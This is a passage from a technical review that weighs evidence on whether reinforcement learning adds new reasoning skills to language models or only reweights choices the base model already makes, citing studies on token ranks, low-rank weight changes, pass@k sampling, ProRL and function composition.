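After that, GRPO discards its answers and samples new ones from the updated model, whereas ReasonMaxxer keeps training on answers that the original base model wrote. It uses 1,000 answers in total, about as many as Zhang, Lu and colleagues' GRPO run used in each of its 460 steps. ReasonMaxxer can fairly be described as one batch of offline reinforcement learning.

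The results suggest that a little RL can produce gains of 10 to 20 points, not that RL is unnecessary. With a single batch, training rewards only choices that the base model made by itself, at a temperature that favours its leading candidates. If training on these choices is enough, the gains don't require a long search for unusual solutions.

Larger gains might require repeated rounds of sampling and training. After each round of ordinary RL, the model writes text that the base model seldom would, and it can then learn how to continue that text. A fixed batch contains few such prefixes. Running ReasonMaxxer for a second and third round, with fresh answers each time, would show how much the repetition adds.

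Equal accuracy also doesn't show that two methods made the same changes. Akgül and colleagues say that ReasonMaxxer recovers the signal that RL captures, but they don't compare its token choices with an RL model's. The three-way count from their study would make that comparison directly.

### Small adapters and single directions

As a second argument that RL's effect is simple, Akgül and colleagues show that it fits into very few parameters. They had an RL model answer 100 problems, then trained an adapter on the base model to reproduce the RL model's next-token probabilities. An adapter with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model matched the RL model's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K for all four pairs of base and RL models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, an adapter with only 688,000 parameters reached 48.2% on MATH-500, compared with 49.2% for the RL model.

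This shows that a small adapter can represent the change when there is an RL model to copy, but not that anyone could find the change without that model. Akgül and colleagues also write that the adapter captures RL's "entire distributional change", but the results they give are accuracies, and two models can solve the same number of problems with quite different token probabilities.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, examined the changes that training itself had made. They subtracted the base model's weights from the RL model's and split the difference for each matrix into simple pieces:

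ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each piece has rank 1. It responds to one direction in the matrix's input (v) and adds to one direction in its output (u), with strength σ. The researchers kept only the strongest piece for each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full change and added it to the base model. Across their models and algorithms, the result kept an average of 99.17% of the RL model's accuracy.

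That percentage is a ratio of accuracies, although the abstract calls it a share of the gain. If a base model scores 60% and the RL model 80%, a model that scores 79.2% has 99% of the RL model's accuracy and 96% of its gain over the base model. The base model itself would already have 75% of the RL model's accuracy.

The enlargement matters more. For DAPO, the first piece is 19.3% of the size of the full change, so scaling it up to that size makes it about five times as strong as it was after training. Accuracy peaked when the piece was at about 0.7 of the full size, still more than three times its original strength. Some of the other strong pieces also improved the base model when used alone. The first piece evidently points in a very useful direction, but in the trained model the other pieces contribute too.

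With SFT, the first piece alone kept 2.5% of the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 100% for DAPO. Distillation on the model's own answers kept 56.4%, which again suggests that the difference between RL and SFT comes partly from the source of the training text.

The direction also settles early. Cai and colleagues found that the first piece changes at a nearly constant rate during training, so they could extrapolate it. After 40% of a DAPO run, Qwen3-8B averaged 46.3% on six tests. Extrapolating from that point gave 53.3%, almost the same as the 53.4% from the full run. Extrapolating after 10% gave only 46.5%. The method uses MATH-500 scores to set the extrapolation, so that test isn't independent. Much of a long run may therefore be predictable, but the first 10% of this one wasn't enough to predict the rest.

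### Small changes in weights, large changes in behaviour

A change this compact in the weights can still have a large effect on what the model writes, because an altered matrix acts at every position. Where two candidates are nearly tied, a shift of 0.03 in their scores is enough to change the word, and the new word becomes part of the input to everything after it.

Cai and colleagues' own results show this chain. They had the model with only the rank-1 pieces write the first 20 tokens of an answer and the base model write the rest, which brought the base model close to the fully trained model's accuracy. The changed words were typically openings such as "Alright" and turning points such as "Wait".

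They also trained Qwen3-4B to play Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, against copies of itself. Its win rate against one of Google's Gemini models rose from 3% early in training to 65% at the end. The rank-1 version, which keeps only one piece per matrix, reached 62%, so it reproduced almost all of a large change in behaviour.

A small change to the weights can do as much harm. Verma used RL to train all of Qwen3-14B's parameters on mathematics. The main groups of weights changed by about a thousandth of their overall size, and no single weight moved by more than 1% of the typical spread in its matrix. Yet accuracy on AIME fell from 45.8% to 22.2% when the model reasoned at length before answering. A 14B model trained through a low-rank adapter stayed at 46.7%. Verma blames changes to the layers that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers, which the adapter couldn't touch,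 but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

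## Whether familiar tokens can add up to new behaviour

In the debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new, "new" has at least three meanings:

- A new token lies outside the base model's top candidates at its position.
- A new solution is a whole solution that the base model would almost never sample.
- A new skill is an ability that comes from training and carries over to unseen problems.

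We can use a token's rank in the base model only to tell whether that token is new. New tokens are rare after GRPO on mathematics, but the experiments with a larger guide showed that familiar tokens can still bring in ability from outside the base model.

### Multiplying the probabilities

A series of familiar choices can be very unlikely as a whole, as in the earlier example of twenty choices like "Wait". The cross-sampling experiments give a more realistic number. With SimpleRL, the base model needed about 13 changed tokens per answer on AIME 2025 and 38 on AIME 2024 to match the RL model.

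Suppose, for illustration, that the base model gives each of the 13 choices a probability of 0.3 and each of the 38 a probability of 0.2.

0.3¹³ ≈ 1.6 in 10 million

0.2³⁸ ≈ 3 in 10²⁷

None of these tokens could count as shifted. A token with a probability of 0.2 always ranks in the top five, because five other tokens at least as likely would take the total probability above 1. The base model would still never make all 38 choices in practice.

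However, any particular long answer is improbable, including the ones the base model writes. If the base model samples from five equally likely candidates at each of 38 positions, any sequence of choices it makes there has a probability of 0.2³⁸. The relevant quantity is the combined probability of all the texts that solve the problem, which Wu and colleagues use to define whether a question is within a model's reach.

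Many choices are also between interchangeable wordings, so a solution may need only a few of the 38. The next table still uses the illustrative probability of 0.2.

| Choices the solution requires | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 99.97% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 28% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 0.3% |
| 38 | 3 in 10²⁷ | Practically zero |

The number of required choices therefore matters a great deal. Accuracy in cross-sampling rose steadily from the first few replacements, which shows that many solutions didn't need all of them. To estimate the number for one solution, researchers could undo its replacements one at a time and have the base model finish the answer repeatedly each time. A simpler approach is to sample from the base model many times and see which problems it solves.

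### Repeated sampling from the base model

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RL versions across several model families. The RL versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32B base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

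"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that RL makes correct solutions easier to sample but doesn't add solutions that the base model lacks. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the RL model solved.

Lucky guesses could distort such comparisons. Each AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing with 1,024 attempts per problem would solve about 64% of them. Language models don't guess uniformly, but faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right number, and the base model has more chances to do this because its answers are more varied.

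To check this, Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to AIME problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found valid reasoning for 5 of the base model's 6 problems and 4 of the RL model's 6. This sample is small, and the programming results are more convincing because a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. The base models overtook the RL models in programming too.

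The RL models' lower variety explains only part of this. When Yue and colleagues raised an RL model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the RL model still fell behind the base model when both had many attempts. The choices that RL promotes may not be the cause, though, since RL-REPLACE used those choices and had a higher pass@256 than the RL model.

Their second argument uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

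perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t) )

Here x is the problem and T is the number of tokens in the answer. The base model predicted the RL model's answers about as well as it predicted the more predictable of its own answers. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that the base model could already produce the RL model's reasoning.

That test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can hide a few unlikely choices. In a 1,000-token answer, 38 choices with a probability of 0.2 raise perplexity by only about 6% compared with an answer in which those tokens were certain. Low perplexity therefore doesn't show that the base model could easily find the whole solution.

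By contrast, a 7B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers far outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. This shows that repeated sampling can detect new solutions. But the training answers came from a much larger model that had gone through RL, so the comparison doesn't rule out that RL can produce new solutions.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on *Tulu 3*, raised a different objection. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he considers the training sets, MATH and GSM8K, too narrow to reveal the limits of RL. His objection applies to the SimpleRL models that supplied most of the results. But Yue and colleagues also tested DAPO-32B and two programming models, one of them trained on 12,000 coding problems, and the base models again caught up with the RL-trained ones.

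Lambert argues more broadly that developers have found it crucial to scale RL up, and none of these experiments tests that. Yue replied that the study focused on models trained with RL directly from a base model, and that OpenAI's models probably had additional fine-tuning and distillation.

### Choosing among ways of reasoning

A model can improve just by using its better methods more often. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, split a model's accuracy on a question q into two factors:

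accuracy = Σ_r p(r | q) · p(correct | r, q)

Here r is a way of reasoning, such as checking after every step or only at the end. The first factor is how often the model uses that method, and the second is how often the method then succeeds. Suppose a model has two methods, one that works 80% of the time and one that works 30% of the time. A base model that uses the better method for 20% of its answers has an accuracy of 40%. If RL raises that share to 90%, accuracy rises to 75%, although neither method has improved.

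Researchers trained models with PPO on number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics problems. To measure each method's success rate, they gave each model an opening that followed one method and let the model finish. After RL, the models favoured the methods with higher success rates, while the success rates sometimes hardly changed. This pattern was clearest in the number puzzles.

This holds only in some cases. In the others, RL may also have improved how well the model carried out a method. For the puzzles and the difficult mathematics, the list of methods also came from the base model's answers, so the analysis couldn't easily detect a method that only the RL model used.

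A mathematical argument also supports selection. According to Akgül and colleagues, Davis and Recht (2025) proved that popular RL algorithms with right-or-wrong rewards all maximise some increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. The optimisation is worthwhile only if the base model already succeeds reasonably often.

GRPO illustrates the point. If s is the chance of success on a problem, its expected first update, for a large group of answers, is

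√( s / (1 − s) ) · g

where g is the average direction that makes correct answers more likely. The factor in front of g is 0.58 when s is 25%, 0.10 when s is 1%, and 0.001 when s is one in a million. In that last case, only about one group of 16 answers in 62,500 would contain a success.

This limits what a model can learn directly from a problem, but practice on easier problems could still raise its chance of solving a harder one. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different team from Yang Yue's) studied this by controlling pre-training, RL and the stage between them, called mid-training. According to Akgül and colleagues, Zhang's team found that RL produced genuine gains only on problems that were difficult but not out of reach.

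Akgül and colleagues count this as evidence that RL selects existing solutions. But it is just as consistent with RL gradually building new skills, since each gain could enable the model to solve slightly harder problems.

### What longer training gains and loses

If skills build up gradually, longer training should help. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that prolonged RL lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. They trained a 1.5B model using GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit and a KL penalty. They also periodically reset the penalty's reference model, which let the trained model keep moving away from its starting point.

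Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *ProRL*, compared the released models with their base model question by question. They sampled each model at least 1,024 times per question and recorded whether any answer was correct. These are the results for the second version of the ProRL model.

| Questions | Both models solved | Only ProRL solved | Only the base model solved | Neither solved |
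|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |
| Total | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |

ProRL failed 175 questions that the base model had solved, and solved 48 that the base model had failed. The gap is partly due to the choice of questions, since the base model had already solved most of them and few were left to gain. In mathematics, ProRL gained 6.6% of the questions that the base model had failed and lost 4.4% of those it had solved. In other subjects, it gained 5.5% and lost 9.8%. These rates aren't a perfect comparison either, because the questions that the base model failed are the hardest ones.

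Some questions also change columns by chance. A model that solves a question once in 1,024 attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts, so two runs of the same model would disagree about such a question almost half the time. Chance could therefore explain some of the 48 gains, but it doesn't explain why losses outnumber gains, because these disagreements would go equally often in both directions.

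The same kind of training had different results on different tasks. On a difficult graph-colouring task, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model was ahead, 40% to 30%. On three other puzzle tasks, the first version of ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts, so those tasks are the best candidates for new solutions.

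Gains in accuracy don't have to come with such losses. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one with SFT and one with DAPO, and sampled 256 answers per question. On a set of olympiad problems, the SFT model solved 49 that the base model had missed and missed 25 that the base model had solved. For the DAPO model, the counts were 25 and 61. The SFT model had worked solutions to imitate, so it could learn from text that it wouldn't have written itself.

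A model's answers can become less varied even as its tokens become more varied. ProRL's average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

### Learning to combine functions

Nobody can be sure which problems in ordinary benchmarks the base model has already seen. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty by inventing a task with 25 string-transforming functions, which they gave meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated adjacent letters and another reverses the string. Applying them in that order turns "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "saehit". A level 1 problem uses one function, a level 2 problem applies a second function to the result of the first, and so on.

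The training had two stages:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned the functions one at a time. It wrote solutions with the definitions in view, then trained on the correct ones with the definitions removed from the prompts.
2. The model practised with the definitions hidden. The problems used only some of the functions, and the tests combined the others.

For the second stage, Yuan and colleagues compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own correct answers. They generated new answers for each round of fine-tuning.

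| Second stage | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on level 1 | Below 25% | Near zero | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on level 2 | 15% | At most 2.6% | – |
| RL on level 2 | 64% | 27% | About 15% |

RL on pairs of functions helped with longer chains that the model had not been trained on. Training on single functions did not help with these chains, although it raised level 1 accuracy to about 90%.

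On the harder problems, repeated sampling gave the opposite result to the one Yue and colleagues found. At level 5, a model trained with RL on levels 1 and 2 led the first-stage model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. At levels 1 and 2, which the first-stage model could often solve given enough attempts, the lead shrank with more attempts, as usual. Yuan and colleagues suggest that studies find no new skills partly because they use problems that base models can already solve.

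The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL on the string task alone, accuracy with three numbers rose from 17% to 35%. A model that hadn't first learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

This is strong evidence for a new skill, but an imperfect one. A model that combined functions flawlessly and applied each one correctly 80% of the time would match the 64% score on pairs, but it would also score 51% on level 3 and 41% on level 4. The actual scores were much lower, at 27% and 15%. Part of the shortfall may arise because some functions lengthen the string, which makes the next step harder.

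Alternatively, the first stage may have created the weakness that RL then repaired. In that stage, the model trained on about 116,000 examples that each used a single function. Afterwards, more than half of its failures on level 3 came from ignoring the composition altogether, and this kind of error disappeared after RL on level 2. RL may have removed this tendency instead of teaching the model to compose. Testing the original Llama on composed functions, with the definitions in the prompt, would help distinguish these explanations.

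Rejection fine-tuning on level 2 should also have broken such a habit, but it didn't, possibly because an answer can be right by luck. Removing repeated letters from "tiheas" changes nothing, so a model that skips that step still gets the correct result, and the fine-tuning then trains it to skip steps.

### What the model needs before RL

In other experiments, RL on separate skills didn't teach models to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed problems that required two at once. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failures to the training, which never rewarded the models for combining skills.

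That can't explain the results of *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025). Models pretrained only on single operations scored 0% on two-step combinations, and GRPO did not improve their score. When combinations made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, accuracy reached 75%.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar limit and notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. It used RL to train models on chains of three to five calculations. RL helped substantially if earlier SFT had included chains of two, but otherwise didn't help at all, even though the model could do the separate calculations.

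Different starting success rates may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some two-function problems when RL began, so it received rewards. A model that starts with chains of three to five may never succeed, so RL would have nothing to reward. Llama had also very likely seen nested functions in code during pretraining, unlike a small model trained only on single operations.

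*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) supports this explanation. It reuses 24 of Yuan and colleagues' functions, and its SFT data includes worked examples of composition. RL then substantially improved performance on combinations that appeared in neither SFT nor RL training. The studies' results differ more on how much composition the model needs to learn before RL than on whether RL can extend it.

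*Composition-RL* (2026) uses tasks closer to ordinary mathematics, joining existing problems so that the answer to one becomes a quantity in the next. With ordinary RL, accuracy on chains of three problems was 40.3% for a 4B model and 58.5% for a 30B model. Adding joined pairs to the training raised it to 69.4% and 78.4%. This shows that training on joined problems helps, but it doesn't show that the base model couldn't solve the chains, because the comparison is with ordinary RL.

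In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the structure of Countdown solutions. The gains from RL carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to expressions with unfamiliar structures. The models learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones, and they still struggled with expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)). A skill learned through RL can therefore transfer to some new problems but not to others that use the same operations.

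### Shortcuts that nobody demonstrated

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, examined the steps within the new solutions. They trained a small model from scratch on a puzzle in which a program can classify every step. The puzzle's rules replace groups of letters with single letters. For example, the rules ae → c and bc → a turn "bae" into "bc" and then "a".

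The pretraining data contained only single steps. RL then rewarded the model for ending on the right letter within 256 tokens. Step-by-step solutions to the harder problems were too long to fit, so the model needed shortcuts such as going directly from "bae" to "a".

The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem, so its chance of solving any given one was probably below 0.3% per attempt. After RL, the model could solve problems at both levels within 16 attempts.

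Early in RL, successful answers mostly used single steps. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 updates and overtook single steps after about 12,500. By the end, most of the shortcuts that combined successive steps were ones the model had already used at earlier checkpoints.

Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to the way GRPO compares right and wrong answers. Suppose n of G answers are right, and a shortcut appears in k⁺ of the right answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. From GRPO's advantage formula, the pressure on the shortcut is proportional to

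k⁺(G − n) − k⁻n

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 right answers and 9 wrong ones. The shortcut's net weight under GRPO is 2 × 12 − 9 × 4 = −12, so GRPO makes it less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong answers and trains the model to copy the shortcut from the two right ones. This difference might also explain why rejection fine-tuning did so badly on Yuan and colleagues' task.

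The harder problems follow the same rules as the easy ones, so the pretrained model could in principle solve them one step at a time if it were allowed more than 256 tokens. RL produced solutions that the model almost never wrote before, but they were shorter ways to get answers that it could also reach with its existing steps.

The shortcuts emerged reliably only if the pretraining data often showed several shortening steps in a row. A similar number of shortening steps scattered among other moves wasn't enough. This fits the composition experiments, where RL extended combinations that the model had begun to learn.

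Abdulsalam and colleagues then tested Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They gave the logical operations meaningless names and used SFT to teach the model to remove one operation at a time. At four levels where removing one operation at a time would exceed the length limit, the GRPO model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. The SFT model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts.

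One of the RL model's shortcuts simplifies "X or (Y xor Y)" to "X", which works because "Y xor Y" is always false. No training example had shown or required this shortcut, but the RL model applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits. The SFT model never used a shortcut it hadn't seen demonstrated. Qwen3 had probably seen this rule of logic during pretraining, so RL may have taught it to apply a known fact in a new notation. But the model still used the rule on problems where it hadn't before, and this kind of transfer can't be detected from token ranks.

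### Connecting skills to token ranks

These experiments measured solved problems and valid steps but not how the pretrained model ranked each token, so they don't show whether new skills require new tokens. The rewriting puzzle would be a good place to check, because after "bae" the single step leads to "bc" and the shortcut to "a". If "a" was the pretrained model's second choice there, RL built the shortcut by reranking, but if "a" ranked near the bottom, the shortcut required a shifted token. Checking token ranks in Yuan and colleagues' models would show whether a model can learn to combine functions using only familiar tokens.

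The rank counts come mainly from mathematics and from models of up to 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues' programming results count problems solved, not token ranks. In code or tool use, a single token can determine which function a program calls or which command an agent runs, so a rare promotion could matter more there than in a mathematical explanation. The largest developers also train far bigger models with much more RL. DAPO already promoted unlikely tokens more often than SimpleRL did, so the low rates in small GRPO runs are a poor guide to larger runs.
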